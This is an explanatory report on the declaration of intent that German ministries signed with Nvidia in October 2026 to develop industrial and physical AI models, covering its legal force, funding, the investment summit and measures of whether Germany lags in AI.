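# Germany's AI partnership with Nvidia, signed in Berlin in October 2026

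## What happened in Berlin, and who took part

On 19 October 2026 two German federal ministries signed a joint declaration of intent with the US chip company Nvidia to develop artificial intelligence (AI) models for robots, machines and factories. The economy and energy ministry and the ministry for research, technology and space signed for Germany, according to EconoTimes' *German Ministries Sign NVIDIA Declaration to Develop Industrial AI Models* (2026). They signed in Berlin on the sidelines of the Invest in Germany Summit, a conference the government had called to attract private investors. Chancellor Friedrich Merz and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared on stage together there that evening.

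The business daily Handelsblatt reported the plan before the signing. On the morning of the signing, the information portal deutschland.de published *Federal Government announces AI partnership with Nvidia* (2026), which reported that around a dozen German companies were likely to join and named three: the engineering group Siemens, Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi and the AI company Black Forest Labs. German reports, such as ntv's *Bund kooperiert mit Nvidia bei Entwicklung von KI-Robotik* (2026), call the document an *Absichtserklärung*, a declaration of intent, while English-language reports often call the same document a memorandum of understanding.

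Nvidia also announced business with German companies that day, separate from the declaration, which involves the German state. Stanciuc (2026), in *Germany signs AI partnership with Nvidia at Berlin investment summit*, reported that Siemens and Nvidia had agreed to work together on AI-operated factories, and that Nvidia had named four German startups it intends to invest in: Agile Robots, Avelios Medical, Mirelo and Reflex Aerospace.

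### Nvidia, industrial AI and the Mittelstand

Nvidia designs graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first built these chips to draw images on screens, which requires many small calculations at the same time. Training a neural network is similar because it mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers. A GPU spreads this work over thousands of small processing units, while an ordinary processor handles far fewer operations at once. Developers now train and run most AI models on GPUs, and many have written their software around Nvidia's programming tools, so switching to another maker's chips takes work as well as money. Bavaria's science minister, Markus Blume, called Nvidia the world market leader in AI chips in *Blume zum Launch der gemeinsamen KI-Fabrik von Telekom und NVIDIA in München* (2025), a press release on a data centre that Nvidia and Deutsche Telekom were launching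 in Munich.

Nvidia sells more than chips. On its blog, it says Germany is installing tens of thousands of its GPUs, running AI models on its software and using its technology in cars and robots. That range explains why ministries interested in factory robots would sign a paper with a chip designer.

The declaration concerns two overlapping kinds of AI. Industrial AI is AI that companies use to design, make and maintain industrial products and plants. Hacker's *NVIDIA and Deutsche Telekom Partner to Advance Germany’s Sovereign AI* lists design, engineering, simulation, robotics and digital twins among the applications of industrial AI. A digital twin is a simulation of a real machine or factory, kept up to date with data from the original. Physical AI is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a robot, machine or vehicle.

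Siemens is testing AI applications linked to Nvidia at a factory in Erlangen, Bavaria, EconoTimes reported. The company estimates that digital simulations could cut the engineering work needed before production of a new circuit board by up to 85%. It also expects that AI-assisted production planning could lower costs by up to 20%. Both are the company's own best-case figures, and the 85% does not apply to the cost of making the boards. All of this is industrial AI, but very little of it is physical AI, because the software simulates and plans while people and conventional machines do the handling. A robot arm that detected a crooked component and corrected its grip would be physical AI.

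Much of German manufacturing happens in firms far smaller than Siemens. Small and medium-sized firms, known as the *Mittelstand*, make up 99% of German companies, according to osna.fm's *Germany Calls for Wider Reforms*. Many of them are highly specialised manufacturers. On stage with Huang, Merz called the Mittelstand "the biggest advantage we have in Germany" and asked these firms to open their data to AI.

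None of the three companies that deutschland.de named in advance is a Mittelstand manufacturer. Two are very large and the third develops AI. Speaking about economic policy in general, Helena Melnikov, chief executive of the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce, argued that better business conditions should benefit all companies and not a select few corporations, osna.fm reported. Under the Nvidia plan, the government wants Plattform Industrie 4.0 to help bring industrial AI to smaller firms, according to EconoTimes. The platform is a German network in which officials, companies, researchers and trade associations work on the digitalisation of industry.

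### The Invest in Germany Summit

The government courted investors because the economy was not growing. In July 2025 the Bavarian economy ministry described three years of stagnation in *Bayerns Wirtschaftsminister kommentiert den Investitionsgipfel mit Bundeskanzler Merz und etwa 30 Unternehmensvertretern* (2025). Merz had told parliament that the Federal Republic had never gone so long without growth, and the engineering association VDMA quoted this back to him that September in *Ihre Rede für die Eröffnung des Maschinenbau-Gipfels* (2025). Merz had also named carmaking, chemicals and mechanical engineering as industries where jobs were at risk. Stanciuc noted that all three were still under pressure from foreign competition when the summit opened.

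By October 2026, Germany's economic growth had picked up somewhat. The state was borrowing to repair infrastructure and help companies move to climate-friendly processes, and Walsroder Zeitung's *Investitionsgipfel in Berlin* (2026) describes this spending as a main driver of the year's higher growth. Economists warned that a lasting upturn had yet to arrive. In the same report, Christian Sewing, chief executive of Deutsche Bank, argued that public investment could give the initial push but that the task was too large for public funds alone. The summit was meant to attract private investment. Merz spoke of a second purpose, "the message investors are sending out" to people in Germany and abroad.

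The summit had two parts, so accounts differ on when it began. On the evening of Monday 19 October, Merz welcomed guests at Kraftwerk Berlin, a disused power station, with Huang as the star guest. The main conference followed on the 20th at ESMT Berlin, a private business school in the former State Council building of East Germany. Stanciuc wrote that Merz opened the summit on the 19th, while EconoTimes had it opening at 9:30 a.m. Berlin time on the 20th, and deutschland.de gives both dates. ESMT Berlin's press release, *Invest in Germany Summit* (2026), mentions only the 20th, the day the school hosted the event.

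The ministries signed the declaration on the Nvidia partnership on 19 October, before the conference sessions started. The government had prepared it in advance and used the summit to present it, so it did not come out of talks among the investors there.

The economy ministry organised the event on the government's behalf. The guest list included around 200 chief executives and other business leaders, from German companies such as Mercedes-Benz, Bayer, Lufthansa and Deutsche Telekom, and from the US aircraft maker Boeing and the AI developer Anthropic. The investment firm BlackRock and the bank Goldman Sachs also planned to send people. The government participants announced by ESMT Berlin were Merz, economy minister Katherina Reiche, finance minister Lars Klingbeil and Martin Blessing, the chancellor's special representative for investment. Knauth (2026), in *Friedrich Merz*, reported from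 dpa news agency material that most of the second day would take place behind closed doors.

Some press coverage was critical. Euronews' *Investment summit* (2026) refers to "early negative headlines". *Berlin News*, a dpa story published on news.de, reported an institute's warning against excessive expectations and asked whether the summit was merely a promotional event. A commentary in the newspaper Berliner Zeitung, relayed by logos-pres.md's *Germany plans investment summit amid economic and industrial challenges*, conceded that a chancellor has to attract investors and can hardly run his country down abroad. But it accused Merz of presenting Germany as a bulwark of stability while German companies preferred to invest elsewhere, and said he should be judged by what companies actually do. These objections concern the government's sales pitch in general and don't address whether the Nvidia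 plan is a good one.

Euronews reports that the government secured new investment from Amazon, the US retail and cloud computing company, alongside the partnership with Nvidia. This investment is separate from the declaration.

### What Merz said he wants

Merz told the audience that Germany was fully committed to becoming "one of the most advanced places in the world" for working with AI and integrating it into industry. He added that he meant the world and not just the European Union. This stated goal concerns the use of AI and does not include building a German rival to the leading American or Chinese AI developers. Germany could meet it with models and chips from abroad, provided that its factories used them well.

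A bolder version is also in circulation, in which Germany wants to be the "world leader in industrial AI". The Polish technology site Benchmark.pl came close to this wording five days after the signing. Its article *Niemcy chcą wyprzedzić świat. Właśnie dogadały się z NVIDIĄ* (2026) says Germany wants to become the world leader in the race to bring AI into factories. That line is the site's own summary and isn't attributed to a named speaker. The closest government statement came after Merz met Huang in 2025, when the government announced that he had stressed Germany's "claim to leadership" in AI, as heise's *Germany wants to lead in AI* reported. That phrase covered AI as a whole and set no rank.

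The agreement's stated aims are more modest still. Telecompaper's *Germany cooperates with Nvidia to advance physical AI* gives them as making the use of industrial AI common and building "a state-of-the-art industrial AI ecosystem in Europe". "World leader" is therefore best treated as a journalist's shorthand, and it would be unfair to hold Merz to it, though his own words also set a demanding goal.

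### Made for Germany and its figures

News reports on the Nvidia declaration also included some very large sums. Most came from Made for Germany, a business initiative that published an estimate of the country's investment potential at the time of the summit. The table compares these sums with Nvidia's own commitment, using figures from EconoTimes.

| Sum | What it is | Period |
|---|---|---|
| €2.9 trillion to €4.1 trillion | Made for Germany's estimate of investment and financing potential in AI, industry, energy, infrastructure and defence | To 2035 |
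| More than €850 billion | Investment in Germany that the initiative's 147 members plan, including more than €200 billion already invested in 2025 | 2025 through 2028 |
| Nearly $10 billion | Nvidia's commitment across Europe, including the four German startups | Not stated |

Four executives founded the initiative: Sewing of Deutsche Bank, Roland Busch of Siemens, Mathias Döpfner of the publisher Axel Springer and Alexander Geiser of the consultancy FGS Global. They presented it to Merz at the Federal Chancellery on 21 July 2025 (Deutsche Bank, *Official presentation of “Made for Germany” at the Federal Chancellery*, 2025). The money belongs to the companies, but Merz has supported the initiative since then and warmly thanked its founders in a speech at one of its events in Hannover (Merz, *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz*, 2026).

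An estimated €4.1 trillion, at the top of the range, could be invested in five broad fields over roughly a decade, but nobody has pledged this money. The initiative named high costs and regulatory burdens as obstacles to further investment, so the potential depends partly on reforms that may not happen. Headlines tended to use only the top figure, which makes the estimate look firmer than it is.

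The €850 billion is more solid, since it adds up what members say they plan to spend. Subtracting the €200 billion for 2025 leaves about €650 billion for 2026 through 2028, or a little under €220 billion a year, which is roughly the 2025 pace. At the launch, 61 companies promised €631 billion by 2028, according to GTAI's *More than EUR 600 Billion in Private Investments Coming in Germany* (2025), a notice from the federal agency for foreign trade and investment. With 147 members the total is about a third higher, and at least part of the increase probably comes from more companies adding their plans. The total also doesn't show how much the members would have invested anyway.

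On the second day of the summit, Merz said that companies wanted to invest €800 billion in Germany, according to ntv's *Merz* (2026). This figure could be confused with the initiative's €850 billion, and like the other sums, it is not a budget for the Nvidia plan.

The €850 billion does not pay for the partnership. Companies had promised most of it fifteen months before the ministries signed anything with Nvidia, and had spent more than €200 billion of it by the end of 2025. The marketing blog Xpert.Digital lists Nvidia among the initiative's participants in 2025, so some of the planned investment may be Nvidia's own, but that would not reserve any of it for the work in the declaration. Nvidia did not disclose an amount for any of the four startups, and money that it puts into them buys a stake in those companies. The ministries and Nvidia announced no budget or delivery timetable for the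 joint development of industrial AI models.

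## What the declaration says and what it binds anyone to do

The declaration sets out a shared aim. The published accounts of it include no obligation for the ministries or Nvidia to pay for, build or deliver anything. Merz did not sign it, although Stanciuc reported that Nvidia's blog presented the plan as a joint one between the company, Merz and two ministries. The economy ministry confirmed the signing but gave no further details. News reports summarise the document without printing its clauses, and they tend to mix its contents with the partners' statements on the day and newspaper reports from the week before.

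### The declaration and the statements around it

The fullest account is EconoTimes' *Germany Seeks to Bring Smaller Firms Into NVIDIA Physical AI Plan* (2026). The table groups the main points by source.

| Point | Origin |
|---|---|
| Advance AI models for physical AI | The declaration |
| Develop specialised, open models for industry | The declaration or a government statement alongside it; EconoTimes gives both versions |
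| Use Nvidia's Nemotron and Cosmos models as a basis | The government, alongside the declaration |
| Involve smaller firms through Plattform Industrie 4.0 | The government, alongside the declaration |
| Invest in four German startups | Nvidia, separately |
| Include around a dozen German companies | deutschland.de, before the signing |
| Spend hundreds of millions of euros of public money | Handelsblatt, before the signing |

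Only the first row is certain. *Bundesregierung unterzeichnet Absichtserklärung mit Nvidia* (2026), a news item that draws on the economy ministry's statement, gives the same aim. The commitment is loose enough that a ministry could meet it by funding a large research project or by holding a series of workshops.

The second row matters because outsiders can download an open model's trained parameters and adapt them under a published licence, so a machine builder could run and change the model without asking Nvidia each time. In its first report after the signing, EconoTimes said the government had outlined the open industrial models separately from the declaration. Five hours later, it described them as one focus of the declaration itself. If the later report is right, Nvidia has endorsed openness as a goal, and the ministries can cite that when they negotiate a contract. If the earlier one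 is right, openness is so far only something the German side hopes for.

The two reports also differ on how the partners would use Nemotron, Nvidia's open language and reasoning models, and Cosmos, its open models that predict or generate how physical scenes develop. According to the first report, the government plans models "based on" Nemotron and Cosmos, while the second calls them possible starting points. The weaker wording would let the partners start from another developer's model, although the government named no alternative.

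It is also unclear how large a part cars will play. *Federal Government announces AI partnership with Nvidia* listed autonomous driving among the aims on the morning of the signing, and Nvidia's account mentions cars alongside robots and machines. But ntv summed up the plan that evening as models for robots and industrial plants. The difference matters to a company like Audi, which could use a factory model in its plants but would need a different one in its cars.

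According to EconoTimes, the government wants the models to draw on industrial data and on manufacturing and engineering expertise. Its stated goals are productivity, competitiveness and technological sovereignty, which is the ability of a country or company to use and change a technology without depending on one foreign supplier. The government attached no figure to any of these goals, so there is no standard yet for judging whether they have been met.

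The government wants researchers and industry to help develop the models, and it counts small and medium-sized companies among the intended beneficiaries. Plattform Industrie 4.0 is supposed to bring them in. Economy minister Katherina Reiche relaunched the platform in early July 2026, more than three months before the signing (*Reiche*, 2026, deutschland.de). She made AI its priority and set a goal of making AI a standard part of industrial work by 2030. That date isn't a deadline for the models planned with Nvidia.

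Nvidia says it has already invested almost a billion dollars in Germany, according to Schwarzwälder Bote's *Bundesregierung und Nvidia wollen KI in der Industrie vorantreiben*. Nvidia did not promise this money, or the startup investments, under the declaration.

### How an earlier proposal coloured the coverage

Handelsblatt reported on 15 October that the government was preparing a state-backed partnership for industrial AI. Government sources confirmed the report the next day, according to the dpa-AFX news agency's *Kreise* (2026). The proposal Handelsblatt described included public money for computing capacity and model training. EconoTimes points out that the reported amount was part of that proposal and that the ministries did not announce it with the declaration.

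On the afternoon of the signing, the Science Media Center, which supplies journalists with expert comment, published statements by five researchers under the title *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026). The introduction described a cooperation to provide more hardware for AI and still mentioned a sum in the hundreds of millions, as hearsay. The researchers had made their assessments before the signing, so they were judging a plan they knew from press reports. According to EconoTimes, the document the ministries signed that evening concerns the development of models.

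A day later Hintze, in *Nvidia-Deal mit Bundesregierung*, still wrote that the partners aimed to mobilise a sum in the hundreds of millions, but noted that the government had given no figures. He listed what remained open: how much each party gets, who will own the models, and which contributions anyone is contractually bound to make. The announcements settled none of these points, which are the main terms of any development contract.

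Hintze also expects the new money to continue SOOFI (Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models), a project whose funding ran out in the summer of 2026. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) runs it with partners that include the Fraunhofer research organisation, Leibniz University Hannover and the Berlin company Merantix Momentum. In August the project presented its first small language model, SOOFI S, which has 30 billion parameters and was trained on about 27 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The SOOFI team would be well suited to some of the new work because it already builds open models, but controlling a robot takes different data and skills from building a language model.

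### Whether the companies have joined

Siemens, Audi and Black Forest Labs were expected to take part, according to deutschland.de. Neither of EconoTimes' two reports after the signing names any company other than Nvidia as a party to the declaration or a confirmed participant in the model work, so all three are still best described as expected participants.

Siemens has a separate agreement with Nvidia on AI-operated factories. That shows the company wants to work with Nvidia, but not that it will give data or engineers to a ministry-led project whose results its competitors might also use.

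### What legal force it has

The ministries and Nvidia signed an *Absichtserklärung*, a statement of what the parties plan to do, usually made before they have agreed on a contract. The English term "declaration of intent" can mislead here, because the translation of the German Civil Code that the justice ministry publishes online uses it for *Willenserklärung*. That is a central concept in the code and means a statement that brings about a legal effect, such as the acceptance of an offer.

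No German statute defines the legal effect of an Absichtserklärung, and the title alone doesn't settle it. A court would look at what the parties wrote to decide whether they meant to bind themselves. Companies often make a few clauses in such papers binding, for example on confidentiality or who bears the costs of the talks, and leave the rest non-binding. The Nvidia declaration could contain such clauses. A binding duty to develop models is much less likely, because a contract needs terms definite enough to enforce, and the partners announced no price, delivery date or product description. If parties have not yet agreed on every point that either considers necessary, the Civil Code presumes in case of doubt that they have not concluded a contract.

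A non-binding paper can still have some legal consequences. Under German law, negotiating parties owe each other a degree of care. If one leads the other to believe that a contract is certain and then breaks off talks without good reason, it may have to compensate the other for money spent as a result, but it would not have to carry out the project. In practice, the pressure to follow through is political. Merz presented the partnership in front of around 200 business leaders, and dropping it quietly would embarrass both him and Nvidia.

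Nvidia is a company, so the declaration is not an international treaty, and the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, did not have to approve it. The government does need parliament's approval to spend money.

### What must follow before money or data moves

A ministry can spend only what the federal budget allows for a given purpose, and the budget gives no outside company a right to the money. To promise payments for later years, as a multi-year model project would require, the ministry also needs parliament's authorisation.

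The cabinet normally approves the next year's draft budget in the summer, and the Bundestag passes it in late November. The partnership was announced on 19 October, too late for the 2027 draft unless officials had already set money aside for it. If they had not, the Bundestag's budget committee has to add an item in the autumn, or the ministries have to pay from existing research and industry programmes.

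Once the money is available, the ministries have two main ways to spend it:

- **A grant** suits research. The ministry usually publishes a call, groups of companies and institutes apply, and the successful ones receive a formal notice that fixes the amount, the purpose and the period. That notice gives them a claim to the money. SOOFI received its federal support as project funding, €20 million by Hintze's account.
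- **A public contract** suits purchases, such as computing time or software. For large orders the ministry normally has to invite bids from across the EU. It can negotiate with a single supplier only in narrow cases, for example when no other company can provide what it needs for technical reasons.

The declaration does not exempt Nvidia from these rules. A ministry that wanted to buy directly from Nvidia would have to justify the lack of competition, and a rival could challenge the decision. Grants to companies can also count as state aid under EU law. The government must then get the European Commission's approval first, unless the grants fit one of the EU's standing exemptions, which cover many research projects up to set limits.

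The choice between the two routes also affects the answer to Hintze's question about who will own the models. In a purchase, the state can negotiate for the rights it wants, whereas federal research grants usually leave the results with the recipients and require them to put those results to use. Either way, a model adapted from Nemotron or Cosmos would also be subject to Nvidia's licence terms.

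Merz appealed to the Mittelstand to open its doors to AI, but firms are not required to do so. A firm that wants to take part would need a separate agreement with the developers on which data it hands over, who may see it, and whether the developers can use it for models that other firms will also run. Joining a network such as Plattform Industrie 4.0 does not settle these terms.

The first firm evidence that the partnership has moved beyond the declaration would be a budget item, a funding call or a tender that mentions the industrial models. EconoTimes reported that the government's next step is to recruit participants through the platform, which comes well before any of these.

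### The British and French precedents

Nvidia had made similar appearances with other European governments in June 2025. Huang shared a stage with the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, at London Tech Week. Wong (2025), in *NVIDIA GTC Paris*, quoted Huang as saying that Nvidia would start an AI lab in Britain and help train the country's developers. Starmer promised £1 billion of public money for computing power. According to Nvidia's blog, France set out plans in Paris the same week for new AI data centres, national computing capacity and open frontier models.

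The British promises were easier to check than the German ones because they included a lab opening and a sum of money, which Starmer specified. The partners in Berlin did not promise a facility or give a figure.

Nvidia marked both anniversaries in 2026 with blog posts, and the one on France has a headline about the country advancing Europe's AI future with Nvidia technology. Nvidia was writing about its own customers, so the posts are weak evidence that the announcements caused whatever was running a year later. For example, the University of Bristol's supercomputer Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia chips, and Nvidia calls it the fastest system in Britain on its blog. It went into full service in July 2025, about a month after Huang and Starmer spoke. But the British government had committed the money for it in 2023, and it would have started up without any declaration in London.

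Germany's own precedent dates from June 2025, when Merz and Huang met and, heise reported, agreed that Nvidia would invest in AI infrastructure with German partners. Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia have since opened their Munich data centre, as GTAI's *Industrial Strength Meets AI Infrastructure* describes. Deutsche Telekom took responsibility for building and running that centre, but the partners in the 2026 declaration have yet to name an organisation to build and run the industrial models.

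## Is Germany falling behind in AI?

Germany trails the United States by a wide margin in computing power, AI models and private investment. But its companies use AI more often than the EU average, and its factories have more robots per worker than American ones. Jensen Huang's warning that the country has been left far behind therefore applies much more to building AI than to using it in industry, which the declaration is mainly meant to promote.

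### The warning and where it came from

Huang gave the warning in London on 16 October, three days before the signing, according to *黄仁勋直接对德国总理说：欧洲都没这个技术，谈什么监管？* (2026), an article in the Chinese daily Global Times (环球时报) that cites the US broadcaster CNBC. He said nothing pained him more than to see such a country left so far behind, and he thought this might be because Europeans overcomplicate things. He said Germany had plenty of talent and advised it to just get going.

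*黄仁勋惋惜：痛心，一个科技水平顶尖的国家却在科技领域远远落后* (2026), from the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), also traces the remark to an interview in London. The two Chinese translations differ on one point. In the first, Germany used to lead in technology, while in the second it still has top-level technology but has fallen behind.

Some outlets made it seem that Huang said this in Berlin. Euronews' *NVIDIA-Chef in Berlin* (2026) went online at 11:48 a.m. on 19 October, hours before he spoke with Merz. Rundschau Online's *Nvidia-Chef sieht Deutschland „weit abgehängt“* (2026) appeared the same day and still listed Huang as an expected guest at the summit. Both reported an older remark, so he can't have been answering anything Merz said on stage.

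Huang aimed this message at several European audiences. *黄仁勋怒批欧洲* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅, reports that in London he also told the British that they had a million reasons to win and somehow always found one not to. In the reported remarks, he gave no figures to support what he said about Germany.

### A softer tone in Berlin

On stage with Merz that evening, Huang was still urgent but no longer reproachful. "You don't have another chance," he said of what he called an industrial revolution, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO urges German manufacturers to adopt AI* (2026). He reassured his hosts that the next wave of AI would be physical, in robots, cars and heavy industry, where Germany has long experience, and that AI could "only augment your capability", not replace it. He described the country's manufacturing data and know-how as a natural resource that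 it should put to better use.

The sharpest exchange came when Merz asked how Europe should regulate AI. Huang replied that there is nothing to regulate if the technology doesn't exist. He wanted rules for particular applications rather than the underlying technology, much as governments regulate products that use the internet. Merz answered that common rules were needed, at least across Europe and ideally worldwide. 环球时报 reported that Huang cut in and asked him to give Germany and the industry a chance.

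Schilling's report for the German hardware site Hardwareluxx summed up the evening in its headline, *Versöhnliche Worte und eine Warnung* ("Conciliatory words and a warning"). Two days later, at Nvidia's developer conference in Berlin, Huang was even more cheerful. He said Europe's AI economy was starting and accelerating, according to ABC News' *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector* (2026). The dpa report in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Technologiekonferenz GTC* said he saw Europe as a key player in AI and not on the losing side.

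Germany's position did not change in those five days. On the 16th Huang was talking to a journalist, on the 19th to a head of government about to announce a partnership, and on the 21st to some 3,000 developers, analysts and journalists. His remarks are better read as encouragement to build and buy than as a measurement, so the claim needs checking against figures he did not choose.

### Five measures

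A country can be behind in AI in at least five ways: fewer of its companies use AI, it has less computing power, it produces fewer important models, it attracts less investment, or its factories are less automated. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys companies' use of AI every year. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks large AI computers. Stanford University's AI Index compiles data on models and investment, and the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, counts robots. The years in the table differ because these organisations publish at different times.

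| Measure | Germany | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies using AI, 2025 (Eurostat) | 26% | 20% | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
| Share of known AI supercomputing power, spring 2025 (Epoch AI) | No separate figure | About 5% | About 75% | About 15% |
| Notable AI models, 2024 (AI Index) | 0 | 3 | 40 | 15 |
| Private investment in AI, 2024 (AI Index) | About $2 billion | No figure used here | $109 billion | $9 billion |
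| Industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, 2023 (IFR) | 429 | 219 | 295 | 470 |

Germany beats the EU average on the two measures most closely related to manufacturing. It does worst at developing AI models, and Europe's share of computing power is also small. This can happen when a country's companies mostly use AI built by others, roughly as German industry already does with office software.

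### Use of AI in companies

Eurostat's survey covers companies with at least ten employees and leaves out some sectors, including banking. Germany's statistical office collects the German data, so its figures match Eurostat's. The share of German companies using AI rose from 12% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2025, while the EU average rose from 8% to 13.5% and then 20%. Germany's lead over the average grew in 2024 and roughly held in 2025. Germany is still far behind Denmark, which reached 42% in 2025.

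In 2024, AI use in Germany was above the EU average among large, medium-sized and small companies. This suggests that Germany's lead is not simply due to having many large companies, which use AI more often than small ones. Among companies with 250 or more employees, 48% in Germany used AI, compared with 41% in the EU. The shares were 28% and 21% for medium-sized companies, and 17% and 11% for those with 10 to 49 employees. Still, five out of six small German companies were not using AI, a problem the ministries want Plattform Industrie 4.0 to help with.

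A more serious weakness of the survey is that a company counts as an AI user if it uses just one of the technologies on Eurostat's list, such as software that analyses text, recognises speech or images, generates language, or steers machines. The Siemens factory in Erlangen and a joinery with twelve employees that uses a chatbot to draft its quotes each add one company to the total. Eurostat doesn't weight the answers by how many employees use the software, how often they use it, or whether it has changed anything in production. Companies across the EU that used AI in 2024 did so most often for marketing and sales, whereas Merz and Huang were discussing industrial AI.

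Other German surveys found higher rates of AI use. The ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, found in mid-2025 that 41% of companies were using AI. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, reported 36% that year among companies with at least 20 employees, up from 20% a year earlier. The three surveys cover different companies and use different questions, so the range from 26% to 41% is unsurprising. All three show rapid growth. The official figure is the safest estimate of the share of companies using AI, since Eurostat uses the same definition for every EU country.

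No survey allows a clean comparison with the United States. The US Census Bureau used to ask companies of all sizes, including those with a single employee, whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks. In mid-2025, about 9% said they had. The bureau later widened the question to cover any business function, and the share rose to about 17%. Both figures are below Germany's 26%, but differences in definitions could account for the whole gap. China has no official survey that asks Eurostat's question.

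These numbers give little support to the claim that German companies are far behind in *using* AI, but they don't refute it either. A measure of how deeply manufacturers have built AI into design, planning and production would be better evidence, but none of the four organisations in the table collects one across Germany, the United States and China.

### Computing power, models and money

The warning is better supported when it comes to computing power. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States 75%, ABC News reported from Huang's conference. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, gave nearly the same figures in the Financial Times that autumn, according to 虎嗅. The EU produces more than a sixth of the world's economic output, so 5% is small relative to its economy.

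The figures were almost a year and a half old by October 2026. 虎嗅 prints Draghi's figures beside a chart credited to Epoch AI, which dates the shares to May 2025 and puts China's at 15%. Epoch AI compiled its list of large AI computers mostly from public announcements and estimated that the list covered only 10 to 20% of the world total. Chinese operators disclose little, so their share is especially uncertain. The American lead is large enough to remain even if the estimates are well off, but the 5% figure is only a rough estimate of a small share.

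The list also sorts computers by location, so a German carmaker that rents processors in Virginia adds to the American share. There is no separate figure for Germany, but individual machines give some idea of the scale. JUPITER, the supercomputer at the Jülich research centre, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips for AI work. Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, had around 200,000 AI chips in the spring of 2025.

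In June 2025, Huang said that Europe's AI computing capacity would increase tenfold within two years, according to investingLive's *Nvidia CEO Huang* (2025). Even if that happens by mid-2027, Europe's share of global capacity will rise only if capacity in the rest of the world grows less than tenfold over the same period.

Germany looks worst on the number of notable models. The AI Index credited American institutions with 40 in 2024, Chinese ones with 15 and European ones with three, all French. Germany had five in 2023. 虎嗅 repeated the 2024 figures in November 2026 without giving the year. "Notable" is partly a judgement, because Epoch AI, which also supplies this data, picks models for reasons such as a technical advance, wide use or many citations. Germany had none on the 2024 list, even though Black Forest Labs of Freiburg released the image generator FLUX.1 that August and xAI soon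 built it into its chatbot Grok. Counts this low swing a lot from year to year, but even a generous recount would not close the gap with the United States.

Private investment follows the same pattern. The AI Index counted about $2 billion for Germany in 2024, against $109 billion for the United States. The American total rose to $286 billion a year later. Even relative to economic output, American investment in 2024 was about nine times as high as Germany's. China's $9 billion that year was nearly five times the German total, but relative to output the two countries were almost level.

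The index counts money that investors put into AI startups. It excludes what companies such as Siemens and Google spend on AI from their own budgets, and much of what the Chinese state spends, so the Chinese figure probably understates the country's total effort. From 2020 to 2025, AI attracted 34% of venture capital in the United States but only 18% in Europe, according to 虎嗅. Europe also had less venture capital to begin with.

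### Robots

Germany had 429 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2023, almost twice the EU average and nearly 50% more than the United States. China had just overtaken it with 470, which received much press attention, but Germany does not appear to have been far behind.

China's robot density depends heavily on how many factory workers one assumes. The IFR counted about 1.76 million robots in China. A density of 470 per 10,000 workers implies a manufacturing workforce of about 37 million, but China's 2018 economic census counted about 105 million people in manufacturing. With that workforce, the density would be around 170, far below Germany's. China is still adding robots much faster than Germany. Its factories installed about 295,000 in 2024, more than half of the world total, while German factories installed about 27,000.

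Most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed, and they don't need AI to do so. Robot density instead shows how many machines are already in place that physical AI could one day control, and how many people know how to run them. Huang praised this strength on stage, but it is unevenly spread. In 2021 the German car industry had about 1,500 robots per 10,000 employees, almost four times the average for German manufacturing, so plenty of Mittelstand firms outside it must have few or none.

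### Can a chip seller's warning be trusted?

Huang's company sells what he recommends. At the Berlin conference he promoted a ready-made computing centre in a box like a shipping container, and said it would cut the time needed to set up a data centre from months to days. *Nvidia's CEO wants every country to build its own AI* (Basu, 2026) describes him as crossing Europe with a multibillion-dollar chequebook. A country that believes it is behind will probably buy more chips, mostly from Nvidia.

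Huang can also exaggerate. Before the discussion turned serious, he told Merz that nobody would invest more in Germany than Nvidia, according to the transcript in 观察者网's *世界科先声”编译：“没技术，谈啥监管？”黄仁勋点完德国，又提中国是“世界唯一* (2026). Nvidia says it has invested almost a billion dollars in the country so far, which is less than the average member of Made for Germany invested there in 2025 alone.

People who don't sell chips have made similar claims. The Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation, a panel of academics that advises the German government, warned in its 2024 annual report that Germany and the EU trailed the United States and China in developing AI. Draghi called for more data centres in Europe. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg of the investment firm General Catalyst told reporters before Huang's speech that "the big bottleneck is compute", though her firm invests in AI companies and would gain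 from cheaper computing power.

The independent commentators disagree with Huang about the remedy. Draghi argued that unless Europe controls some link in the AI value chain, growth and sovereignty will work against each other. Buying more Nvidia products would ease the shortage of computing power without giving Europe control of such a link. Using computing capacity to measure a country's progress in AI also favors Nvidia, since that capacity consists largely of Nvidia chips. Computing capacity is a reasonable measure of who can train large models, but a poor measure of whether companies such as a pump manufacturer in Swabia use AI well.

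Huang's explanation, that Europeans overcomplicate things, is only partly right. In 2024 the German statistical office asked companies that had considered AI but did not use it what had stopped them. Of these, 71% cited a lack of knowledge, 58% uncertainty about the legal consequences, and 53% concerns about data protection. The legal and data protection concerns fit Huang's complaint and his quarrel with Merz over regulation. But lack of knowledge is a different problem, because a company without people who understand AI has to hire or train them, or find a supplier to do the work, before it can start.

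Merz did not dispute the warning on stage, but pointed to signs of progress. He said Ola Källenius, the head of Mercedes-Benz, had shown him a model of the new S-Class and promised that the car would drive itself in Germany by the end of 2026. According to 观察者网's transcript, Merz also said Germany had a chance to become one of the world's leading countries, or even the leader, in spreading AI through manufacturing. His remark gives some basis for the phrase "world leader", which Benchmark.pl used without naming a speaker, but he described only a possibility.

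Merz also proposed meeting Huang at least once a year to review Germany's progress in AI, according to EconoTimes' *Merz Seeks Annual AI Talks With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Their assessment would depend heavily on what they measured. Germany could double its computing capacity by buying chips while five out of six small companies still used no AI. Bringing AI into thousands of workshops would be closer to what the government says it wants from the partnership, but it could barely change Germany's place in rankings of AI models and investment.

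## Getting manufacturing data from companies

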